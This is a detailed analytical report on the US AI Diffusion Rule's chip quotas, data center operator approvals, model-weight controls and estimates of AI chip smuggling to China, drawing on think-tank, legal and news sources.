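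A uniform quota is easier to justify than the particular amount BIS chose. If the danger is that someone trains a very powerful model where the US government can't protect it, the size of the largest cluster matters most, and a cluster of 200,000 chips is no safer in a populous country than in a small one. BIS called the quotas a "uniform default" and wrote that they would encourage large buyers to seek approval as data center operators, which required security measures. The quota could only do this if it was too small for countries with big plans. But BIS applied the limit to whole countries rather than to clusters, which weakens the argument. A thousand Indian hospitals and universities buying chips for ordinary research could have filled the quota just as one giant training site could, though many of them could have used the exception for small orders.

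### Where the quota would have been too small

Analysts usually describe data centers by the electricity they can supply to their equipment, so it helps to convert the quota to megawatts too. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a full quota of H100s would need some 64 megawatts, or perhaps 80 with networking and cooling. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, and Harithas gives a figure of 130 kilowatts a rack for this generation of equipment. At that rate, a full quota of GB300s would need much less power, about 24 megawatts before cooling.

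In early 2025, companies were planning far more than that in several second-tier countries. Harithas, again using SemiAnalysis data, expected Malaysia's data center capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 megawatts in 2027. He put India's planned capacity at about 3,000 megawatts. In Brazil, Scala Data Centers was expanding a campus in São Paulo beyond 350 megawatts and proposing another 4,750-megawatt campus called AI City.

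These totals overstate the demand for chips that would have counted. Much data center capacity is for websites, storage and other ordinary computing, companies often announce more than they build, and approved operators would have been outside the quota. But H100s using a little over 2 percent of the projected capacity would have filled the quota in Malaysia, and less than 3 percent would have filled it in India. With GB300s, about 1 percent would have been enough in either country.

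Malaysia would almost certainly have passed that point. Developers had designed nearly half of its projected capacity, about 1,700 megawatts, for Nvidia's most advanced chips. That is enough for more than 20 quotas of H100s. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysia's total capacity by 2027. Even if all of that came out of the 1,700, the rest would have been enough for more than ten quotas. The Malaysian group YTL alone had a $4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia for supercomputers and cloud services. That sum includes more than chips, but it is over three times the estimated cost of a full quota. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote of Malaysia's "stranded capacity", meaning buildings that would be ready but lack enough chips to fill them.

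In India, the quota's effect would have depended more on who owned the chips. American cloud companies planned much of the new capacity and were the most likely to get special approval. But Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of the Indian company Reliance Industries, had also announced a 3,000-megawatt campus at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, and was expected to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips for it. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, even a tenth of that campus would have held about 150,000 chips, while the national quota would have allowed only 13,000 to 22,000. Reliance would have had to get approval as an operator or change its plan.

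Brazil is the least certain of the three. AI City was only a proposal, expected to cost more than $90 billion, although the site was next to an idle 3,000-megawatt substation. Without AI City, the quota might have lasted for some time. The São Paulo campus would have used up the quota only if H100s had taken almost a quarter of the campus's 350 megawatts, or GB300s about a tenth.

Brookings also predicted that large markets such as India and Brazil would run short, but its reason was that approved American companies could place only a limited share of their computing power in any one country. It did not mention the national quota. The limits on companies mattered because a country that had filled its quota would have depended on approved operators for nearly all further large projects.

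## Small orders and approved data center operators

A country that had filled its quota could still have received AI chips. Small orders did not count toward the quota, and neither did chips for a "validated end user", meaning a data center operator that BIS had approved in advance. An operator could apply for universal approval, which covered every country outside the third tier, or for approval in a single country.

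Chips passing through a country's factories and warehouses under the supply-chain exception did not count either, as long as the private companies holding them trained no models on them and kept records of how many came in and went out.

### Up to 1,700 chips a year

Each calendar year, a buyer could receive chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million without anyone applying for a license. That is about 1,700 H100s or 750 B200s. At the price Harithas used for the national quota, 1,700 H100s would have cost about $43 million. The buyer could spread the purchases over any number of sellers and shipments.

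BIS considered this amount "well below" what training the most advanced models requires. That is right for a single year's allowance, because 1,700 H100s would need roughly four to six years to perform 10^26 operations at the speeds of real training runs. But the allowance reset each January, and BIS did not discuss buyers who would use it every year. Three full allowances total 5,100 H100s, which could do the same work in less than two years.

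In the regulation's text, as AGORA reproduces it, the buyer is the "ultimate parent entity" that owns the chips, so a conglomerate with ten subsidiaries would have had one allowance to share among them. BIS also required the seller to ship directly to the buyer, and excluded sales through distributors and transfers within a country. This would have been inconvenient for universities and hospitals that buy their servers from a local dealer.

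Before using the exception, the seller needed a certificate in which the buyer promised not to pass the chips on to prohibited users or for prohibited uses, and stated that it had not already received its 26.9 million TPP for the year. The seller had to email BIS a copy within 30 days of the export. It also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more, and the buyer had to notify BIS when it reached its annual limit. BIS would therefore have received a certificate for a Brazilian university's purchase of 50 chips, but not necessarily for a Belgian company's purchase of 10,000. But the certificate did not have to state the number of chips, so for shipments below 200 H100s BIS would have relied on buyers to count their chips honestly.

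The White House said that the "overwhelming majority of chip orders" were small enough for this exception. That may well have been true, but the share of orders can differ greatly from the share of chips, because one order of 50,000 chips contains as many chips as a thousand orders of 50.

Ten unrelated companies that each bought their full small-order allowance in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would together have received 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the national quota of 50,000. India has many companies that could spend $43 million a year on chips, so the limit on ordinary business use there would have been much looser than 50,000 chips. The quota would mainly have constrained companies that wanted several thousand chips at once.

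### Universal approval

BIS had introduced advance approval for data centers in October 2024, and in the AI Diffusion Rule it divided this into the universal and one-country versions. A company could apply for universal approval only if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a first-tier country. The applicant had to own the chips. Once approved, it could equip data centers in any first- or second-tier country without applying for licenses. It had to notify BIS 180 days before the first delivery to a new data center and 60 days before moving chips between countries.

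In exchange for this freedom, the company had to limit where it put its chips. BIS set the limits as percentages of the total AI computing power that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned worldwide. The table applies these limits to an imaginary US cloud company that owns the equivalent of one million H100s.

| Location | Maximum share | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Any one second-tier country | 7% | 70,000 |
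| All second-tier countries together | 25% | 250,000 |
| All countries outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |

This company could have put 70,000 H100 equivalents in Malaysia, 40 percent more than Malaysia's entire quota, without using any of that quota. To place its full 250,000 in the second tier, it would have needed data centers in at least four countries. It could then have put another 250,000 in allied countries such as Japan and Germany before reaching the 50 percent limit.

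The 50 percent limit applied only to companies headquartered in the United States. A French company with universal approval would have had to meet the other two limits but could have put most of its chips in Norway.

The limit was 7 percent of the company's own AI capacity, so the number of chips allowed would have risen as the company grew. Defense One (2025) described it as 7 percent "of global AI capacity", which could be misread as a share of the world's chips. For each chip in Malaysia, a US company at the limit would have needed at least seven in the United States. It could have raised the number it was allowed in Malaysia by adding chips in the United States.

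The law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that a requirement of this kind had no precedent in the US export regulations, and compared it to the Commerce Department's efforts to get leading chipmakers to produce more in the United States. Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can obtain, but BIS was also telling American companies how much of their own equipment to keep at home. This was the most direct way to achieve Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest training sites in the United States and allied countries.

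The percentages would have restricted a smaller company much more. A company with 100,000 H100 equivalents in total could have put only 7,000 in any one second-tier country, even if its plans centered on that country.

### Approval for one country

Every company approved for a country had the same allowance there, regardless of the company's size. A company needed a separate approval for each additional country, and each approval came with its own allowance. The allowance limited the chips a company could have installed in that country at any time, and it was to rise each quarter until the start of 2027.

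| Period | Allowance (million TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
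| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Every allowance in the table is a multiple of 15,825 TPP, which is almost exactly the score of one H100. BIS evidently worked in round numbers of H100s, raising the allowance by 20,000 a quarter at first and by 50,000 a quarter from the spring of 2026. So it must have heavily rounded the results of its analysis of training clusters.

Defense One gave the allowance as 320,000 chips over two years. That was the ceiling for 2027, and an operator approved in early 2025 could have installed only an eighth of that number at first.

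Once a company had approval, its new chips would count toward its own allowance instead of the national quota. BIS illustrated this on its web page for the rule with an imaginary "company ABC".

BIS did not limit how many operators it could approve in a country, so a country could in principle have had far more AI computing power than its quota if BIS trusted the companies that owned it. For example, three approved operators in India could together have installed 960,000 H100 equivalents by 2027, about 19 times the national quota.

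Even this allowance would have been tight for the largest projects. The 2027 allowance equals the TPP of about 141,000 B200s or 85,000 GB300s, which would have filled less than a tenth of Reliance's planned campus at Jamnagar. But Reliance might not have built much more than that by the end of 2027.

BIS opened this kind of approval to companies from the first tier as well as the second, as the law firm Covington correctly stated, though Gibson Dunn described it as available to second-tier companies. The percentage limits applied only to companies with universal approval, so an American company could have sought approval for Malaysia alone and received the fixed allowance instead of 7 percent of its total. By 2027 the fixed allowance would have been larger for any company with less than about 4.6 million H100 equivalents worldwide. It is unclear from the regulation whether a company could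 have held both approvals and used the looser limit.

### The conditions of approval

BIS's guidelines for approved operators covered buildings, computer networks, staff, suppliers and owners. Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle its unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator also needed procedures to prevent anyone, presumably including the host government, from seizing the chips.

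Staff with unescorted access had to pass a background check. The operator was to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a third-tier country, or for a company on a US blacklist. Anyone who had worked for another company based in a third-tier country needed extra vetting. Because the third tier included Lebanon and Iraq as well as China, these conditions would have affected hiring in the Gulf, where data centers recruit from across the region. Read literally, the guidelines would have excluded a Lebanese engineer who had once worked for a ministry in Beirut.

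The condition on Chinese equipment was probably the most expensive for many companies outside the United States. An operator had to show that it had eliminated its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in the third tier. It also could not use any equipment or services on a US telecommunications blacklist, which includes Huawei and ZTE. The guidelines are unclear about which parts of a company these requirements covered. They define the operator as including its parents and subsidiaries, but the application form covers only keeping Chinese equipment out of the "data-center environment and supply chain". Depending on the reading, a telephone company that wanted to run AI data centers might have had to replace a national mobile network built by Huawei, or only the equipment connected with its data centers.

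Operators had to count their chips twice a year, by 1 February and 1 August, and report the totals for each facility, including any chips lost, broken, moved or sold. Another part of the regulation required an inventory by 15 January and 15 July, so operators would have filed four reports a year. The government could have compared these with sellers' export filings. Its notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* announced two new codes for those filings, C76 and C77, to identify shipments to the two kinds of approved operator.

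An applicant for one-country approval also had to explain how it could verify that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring "ping times", the delay before a chip answers a message from a secure server nearby. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometers away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since a busy network can also cause delay.

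Operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main standards for site security, cybersecurity and staff. None had to, because BIS told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### Did the rule favor American cloud companies?

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis subtitled their analysis in part "Microsoft Regulatory Capture," suggesting that Microsoft had gotten regulation that suited its interests. The text of the rule shows that the largest American cloud companies got favorable terms, but it cannot show who influenced BIS.

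A company like Microsoft or Google could have applied once for universal approval to build data centers across most of the world. BIS said it would decide complete applications for this approval within 30 days, "as appropriate", and add no conditions beyond the published guidelines. For one-country approval, BIS set no deadline and could impose further requirements depending on the location.

A local company's eligibility might also have depended on its government. Under the guidelines, a company from a second-tier country was eligible for one-country approval only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. The main text of the regulation is milder, stating that BIS "may" seek assurances from the host government first. Under the stricter wording, an Indian operator with perfect security could have failed to qualify because India and the United States had not reached an agreement.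 Even after approval, it could have lost its status if either government withdrew from the arrangement.

Under a clause that attracted little attention, when one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed the same kind of approval. An American company using its universal approval in Brazil could not have let an independent Brazilian partner run the chips, because a company based and owned in Brazil could not get universal approval. The partner could still have provided the building, electricity and guards. That would have been useful business, but it would have taught the partner little about running AI systems.

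The exception for small orders had a similar clause. If a first-tier company owned the chips and someone else operated them, the owner could count them against the operator's annual allowance instead of its own. An American cloud company could have supplied 1,700 H100s to each of several Brazilian customers every year without using its own allowance. A Brazilian cloud company doing the same would have had a single allowance for all its customers.

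Reporting requirements also differed between operators. Operators had to report shareholdings by anyone in a third-tier country, but BIS waived this for very small holdings in companies listed mainly on first-tier stock exchanges. A company listed mainly in Mumbai, for example, could not have used the waiver. One-country operators, unlike universal operators, also had to give BIS a list of their current customers. A local cloud provider might reasonably have hesitated to give that list to the US government, because its largest competitors were American.

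BIS treated the two groups differently partly because American companies have executives and assets that US courts can reach, which makes the threat of punishment more credible. BIS also said that it regarded American leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and that US developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep that lead. Helping American companies expand was therefore partly a purpose of the rule, and BIS had more or less acknowledged what a critic might call favoritism.

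The size of the allowances is a better reply to the charge. A local operator with one-country approval could have installed 100,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, while an American company using universal approval would have needed 1.4 million worldwide to place as many in the same country. Local customers could also have rented computing power from either kind of operator. So the rule left room for a large national cloud company in India or the United Arab Emirates. But reaching that scale would have been slower and less certain for the local company than for its American rival, and a medium-sized firm might not have been able to afford the security measures.

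When the rule came out, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said he was confident the company could comply fully with the security standards and serve its customers around the world. But in late February 2025 he asked the Trump administration to keep those standards and drop the numerical limits on second-tier countries. That would have suited Microsoft well, since a large company already selling cloud services to the US government could meet the standards more easily than most competitors. The 50 percent limit was probably not a great burden to Microsoft either, because the company had said in January that more than half of the roughly $80 billion it was spending on AI data centers that fiscal year would go to the United States.

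Oracle opposed the whole rule, but its complaint about "market allocations" fits the percentage limits better than the national quotas. Companies could compete for chips within a country's quota, while the percentages tied each company's possible share of a foreign market to its size at home. Oracle was a smaller cloud provider than Microsoft and had large plans in Malaysia, so the 7 percent limit was especially restrictive for it. A company with 200,000 H100 equivalents worldwide could have put 14,000 there, compared with 70,000 for a company with a million. The percentages therefore favored the biggest American companies, even over smaller American ones. Oracle could have avoided them by seeking approval for Malaysia alone, but it would have had to give BIS its customer list and accept any extra conditions BIS attached to operating there.

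## Smuggling, rented computing and model weights

The Biden administration defended the quotas and the limits on data center operators as security measures. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to that assessment, AI models could enable advanced military applications, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and aid mass surveillance. BIS wrote that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, for example, could give amateurs protocols and troubleshooting advice for making a weapon cheaply.

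Those dangers are a reason to keep the best models away from hostile governments and terrorists. The reason for also limiting chip sales to countries like Portugal was that China was getting access through third countries to chips it could not buy directly. Gibson Dunn explained that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips, and that after the controls of 2022 and 2023 they turned increasingly to renting computing power in data centers abroad. Axios reported that a US official on a press call also mentioned attempts to set up remote computing facilities in third countries.

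Officials also worried that a company that trained its most capable model in a poorly guarded data center abroad could lose it to thieves. BIS thought foreign subsidiaries were an even greater risk for model weights than for chips, because anyone who has copied the weights can send them across the world instantly. The White House wrote that it was essential not to "offshore this critical technology".

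Commerce Secretary Raimondo said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) that the rule would help keep the most advanced AI "out of the hands of our foreign adversaries". According to Fortune, she also told reporters that the United States led the world in AI and that it was "critical that we keep it that way". These are different aims. A quota for Switzerland helps the United States stay ahead of Switzerland, but it does little to keep AI from adversaries unless Swiss buyers are passing chips on.

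### Front companies

The quota was BIS's main limit on large-scale smuggling. Smugglers generally buy chips in a country where the sale is legal and then move them to China, so a cap on that country's imports also limits how many chips they can smuggle out. The license requirement would have given BIS a buyer's name and a purchase order for every large sale in countries like Malaysia, where sellers had needed no license for ordinary customers. The headquarters test kept Chinese subsidiaries from buying in their own names, but they could still try to buy under someone else's.

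Quotas could not stop Chinese companies from designing their own AI chips and ordering them from foreign factories under false pretenses. BIS addressed this in a companion rule that took effect on 16 January 2025, described in Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). Factories had to presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer or finer process was a controlled AI chip. They could set the presumption aside if a designer trusted by BIS vouched for the chip's performance, or if a trusted packaging company attested that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. In the same week, BIS blacklisted 14 Chinese companies and two Singaporean ones, including the chip designer Sophgo, partly because it feared that they would pass chips to Huawei.

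### Training for foreign customers

BIS dealt with rented computing mainly through its conditions for approved data center operators. In the text that AGORA reproduces, an operator needed BIS's permission to train any model covered by the new control on weights at a site outside the first tier. It also needed permission to rent computing power to a company based outside the first tier for such training, wherever the data center was. An approved American cloud company could therefore have run its chatbot in Malaysia, but it would have needed permission to train its next flagship model there or to rent a cluster in Virginia to an Indian company for training a model of that size.

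Buyers using the exception for allies had to make a similar promise about rented computing. BIS added a warning for all other cloud providers to its guidance on suspicious transactions. It said a provider that helped a company from outside the first tier train one of the largest models ran a "substantial risk" of assisting an illegal export, because the customer could download the finished weights. BIS advised the provider to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

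Approved operators could fine-tune an existing model abroad (train it further for a particular purpose), using up to 25 percent of the operations used in its original training. A company that had trained a model in Texas with 2 × 10^26 operations could have used another 5 × 10^25 in São Paulo to improve the model's Portuguese. The allowance was generous, since that much fine-tuning would take 50,000 H100s about a month at realistic speeds.

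Operators could also rent computing power to anyone for inference (running a finished model), except for the banned uses. BIS wrote that it would prohibit this only if the government restricted computing inside the United States in the same way. That principle is sensible, because a Chinese company turned away in Malaysia could otherwise have rented the same chips in Virginia, but it would have left much of remote access unrestricted.

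Gibson Dunn described the rule as an attempt to close the loophole by giving favorable terms only to data centers that did not offer AI computing to Chinese customers. The regulation's conditions are narrower and cover only the training of very large models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 with about 3 × 10^24 operations, judging by the model's published size and amount of training data. That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so a company could have rented chips abroad to train a dozen such models and stayed well below it.

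The certificate for small orders did not include a promise about training. BIS could have added one to licenses issued under a quota, but the regulation did not require it to. If a customer had trained a very large model on those chips, BIS would have had to rely on its export control on the model's weights.

### Which weights needed a license

BIS applied the control to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if their training took 10^26 operations or more. The count included later training such as fine-tuning but not collecting and curating data. BIS used the number of operations as a proxy for a model's capability. In January 2025 the threshold was about double the operations used to train the most advanced models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), so the control would not have affected any model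 that existed then.

Published weights were exempt, however capable the model, because an export license cannot keep a file from China once anyone can download it. BIS applied the same reasoning to closed models that were no better than published ones. It would work out how many operations a developer would need to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, judged by widely used benchmarks. Closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt. Covington wrote that the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, and the Department of Energy would determine which published model was the most advanced. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it.

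If matching the best published model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no license, even though it was over the original threshold. The threshold would have risen further as developers published better models. The publisher's nationality made no difference, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by publishing a strong enough model.

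BIS described this exemption in two slightly different ways. Its press release exempted closed models that were "less powerful" than the best open one, while the regulation compares the number of operations used in training. A developer that used 4 × 10^26 operations inefficiently and produced a mediocre model would have been exempt under the press release but would have needed a license under the regulation.

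A company could also have trained a published model further and kept the result private. Perkins Coie explains that BIS would control such a model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. A company could have added 10^26 operations to a published model trained with 3 × 10^26 without triggering the controls, because the addition would be exactly a quarter of the new total. The limit on fine-tuning by approved operators, which applied to models already under control, was stricter. It was a quarter of the original training alone, or 7.5 × 10^25 operations for a model originally trained with 3 × 10^26.

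Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the rule as "national security 101", Axios reported. But groups like his also wanted export controls to take account of open models. They had a point about consistency, because publishing a model that can help amateurs make a biological weapon is more dangerous than sending it to one guarded data center in Warsaw. BIS's exemption for open models makes sense only if the aim is to restrict the models the government can still control.

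### Who could hold the weights

For model weights, BIS in effect divided countries into two groups rather than three. Companies based in the first tier could receive controlled weights without a license anywhere outside the third tier, as long as they stored them securely. BIS would presume denial of a license for any other company, whether Polish or Chinese. An American cloud company could have kept a controlled model on its own servers in Warsaw and sold access to Polish customers, but a Polish company could not normally have had its own copy.

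BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad if the developer had used controlled chips. An Indian company that trained a very large closed model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips would have needed an American license to send the weights to its own office in Singapore, which BIS would have denied by default. The law firm Gibson Dunn called the scope of this claim "breathtaking". It doubted that BIS could enforce such claims abroad and questioned whether foreign developers would know about this one or accept it. Enforcement would also have been hard because weights can be sent electronically, without passing through customs inspection.

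The rule was more lenient about foreign employees. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export to that person's country. BIS waived the license requirement for permanent, regular employees of first-tier companies, so a Chinese citizen on the staff of a California laboratory could have worked with controlled weights without a license. Requiring licenses would have disrupted companies that hire heavily from abroad, but under the waiver BIS relied on the companies' own vetting to stop theft by insiders.

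Companies had to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the whole model within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow, thoroughly reviewed interface. Extracting a model with a trillion one-byte weights in six months would require about 63 kilobytes a second. A popular chatbot sends out far more text than that, so its developer would have had to give users access only through such an interface.

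### How many chips reached China

The quota's value against smuggling depends on how much smuggling there was, which nobody has measured directly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), contains the best-known early estimate, a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers ran many simulations of two smuggling routes, varying the assumed volumes. On one route, shell companies bought small quantities from resellers and sent them on. On the other, real cloud providers acted as fronts, buying large quantities from server makers and sending part of them to China.

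The researchers based their assumptions on reports by six news outlets and on their own search of Chinese online marketplaces. Some sellers had told reporters that they relabeled shipments as tea or toys. The researchers found 132 marketplace listings for controlled chips, and the sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a seller can advertise chips that it does not have. The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

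*Diversion and resale*, published by the research organization Epoch AI in April 2026, gives a larger estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025 and a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total. Epoch AI used two methods. On the exporting side, it added up the alleged cases, about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume per seller. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

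Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling depends most on the share of smuggling it assumes is detected. It used a median of 25 percent and a range from 10 to 80 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether those crimes are a good guide to chip smuggling, where the goods are large and there are few manufacturers.

The table includes an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. It gives all the figures as Epoch AI reports them, in H100 equivalents. The CNAS median is lower than CNAS's own figure of 140,000 chips because many of those chips would have been older and weaker than the H100.

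| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its count of Chinese sellers, so an error by CNAS could affect all of them. Even so, the low end of Epoch AI's range equals nearly six national quotas.

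China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has to deceive the exporting country but can declare the goods openly in China, where selling the restricted AI chips is legal. But two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone, and not every server contains AI chips.

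Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in July 2025 that chip smuggling got more attention than it deserved (Combs, 2025, *AI chip smuggling 'gets more airtime than it should'*). "We're not talking about like a bag of diamonds," he said. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons.

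Freight companies routinely carry goods heavier than AI chips, although the chips' weight does make them harder to hide in a suitcase. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concluded that evasion was probably more common than suspected because smugglers combine several tactics. The cases that became public in 2025 and 2026 also make Huang's statement hard to defend, although courts have so far confirmed very little of the total.

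### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions.

The larger case involves Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department charged several of its employees, and authorities arrested an executive. Prosecutors accuse the employees of steering $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers would contain about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

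Prosecutors were more cautious about how much reached China. They specifically alleged that $510 million worth of servers arrived there in April and May 2025. Elsewhere in the indictment, they said that the intermediary could not store or use that many servers and that most of those it ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. These are charges, and Epoch AI allowed that only half of the $2.5 billion worth may have reached China.

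The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, is weaker. It comes mainly from Bloomberg's reporting, and no one had been charged in the case when Epoch AI published its estimate. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI therefore included the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing. BIS later blacklisted the company, an administrative decision that does not require proof in court.

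The confirmed quantities are much smaller. A plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. Their computing power is less than 1 percent of the total in Epoch AI's list. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million, and news reports linked the case to Nvidia chips.

### What a quota would have stopped

A quota would have most affected buyers as large as these. Even if none of Megaspeed's chips was stronger than an H100, its imports amounted to 2.7 national quotas. Some of the chips arrived before 2025 and would not have counted, but the company could not have kept growing at that rate on ordinary licenses. It would have needed approval as a data center operator, which meant letting BIS examine its ownership for Chinese influence and reporting its chips at each site twice a year. Those reports would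 have made a shortfall of 50,000 chips hard to conceal.

The quota itself would only have limited how many chips could be smuggled through each country. Since one buyer could use up a whole quota, a front company with convincing paperwork could have bought 50,000 H100s and sent them all to China. Smugglers could also have used several countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines would together have had quotas for about 300,000 H100s, roughly the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

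Small orders were a bigger gap, since a buyer could receive 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Shell companies buying small quantities were one of the two smuggling routes in the CNAS model, and a Chinese vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips from him at a time. Sellers would have had to notify BIS before shipping an order of that size, so BIS would at least have had a record to investigate. But about 190 shell companies, each using its full allowance for two years, could have obtained 650,000 H100s. Setting up that many companies would be laborious, but possible for a trade this profitable.

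A single allowance of 1,700 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about two months at realistic speeds. BIS had judged the allowance only against the needs of much larger models. Raimondo said that gaming chips were also exempt, even those that "can approach the capability of AI chips", according to The Washington Times (2025).

China would have kept most of its computing power even if smuggling had ended. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) and attributes most of it to Chinese-made chips and computing rented through the cloud. The quota would have made rented computing scarcer by leaving fewer chips in Malaysia for ByteDance to lease. But approved operators could have imported chips outside the quota and rented them to Chinese companies for inference.

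The growth of the trade through Malaysia and Singapore in 2025 fits the administration's warnings, but it cannot show what quotas would have prevented. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 attributed 18 percent of revenue to customers billed in Singapore, while shipments there made up less than 2 percent of it. Companies often use Singapore as a billing center for equipment that goes elsewhere, so high sales there are not evidence of smuggling. Much of Malaysia's growth came from genuine data centers with real customers.

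The AI developer Anthropic argued in 2025 that delaying the rule would give China a window to smuggle chips through third countries. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling did triple, from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Part of the increase came from more powerful chips, since the number of chips rose by only about two-thirds. Another part probably came from Washington's separate decision in April 2025 to restrict H20 sales to China, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers. The Super Micro shipments that prosecutors described most specifically took place in April and May 2025. Exporters did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May, so many of those servers would probably have left before any quota applied.

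Enforcement would have been difficult too. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, were more than double BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls. Under the rule, BIS would also have had to handle license applications from some 150 countries, certificates, chip counts and site inspections. CNAS and CSIS proposed measures that could work with or without quotas. CNAS recommended raising BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million and having chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. CSIS proposed certified distributors and approved shipping companies.

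## Whether quotas would have driven buyers to Chinese suppliers

Chip companies objected that the quotas would help China even if they reduced smuggling, because customers who could not buy enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. Whether they were right depends mainly on how many competitive AI chips China can make and how many of those it can spare for export.

### The case against the quotas

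Brookings gave the fullest version of the argument. It expected the rule to leave large markets short of chips and to raise prices. Brookings predicted that governments would respond by developing supply chains that used too little American technology for BIS to claim authority over the chips. It thought Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates could all afford the investment, and that the limits would push countries toward closer technology ties with China. Foreign chipmakers would then take customers from American ones.

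The last step in the argument is that a Chinese chipmaker that won these foreign sales would have more money for research. American chipmakers now use that income to develop faster chips, and the industry's success draws entrepreneurs and graduate students to the United States. The Chinese chipmaker would also gain programmers abroad who knew its software, and their programs would make its chips more useful to later customers.

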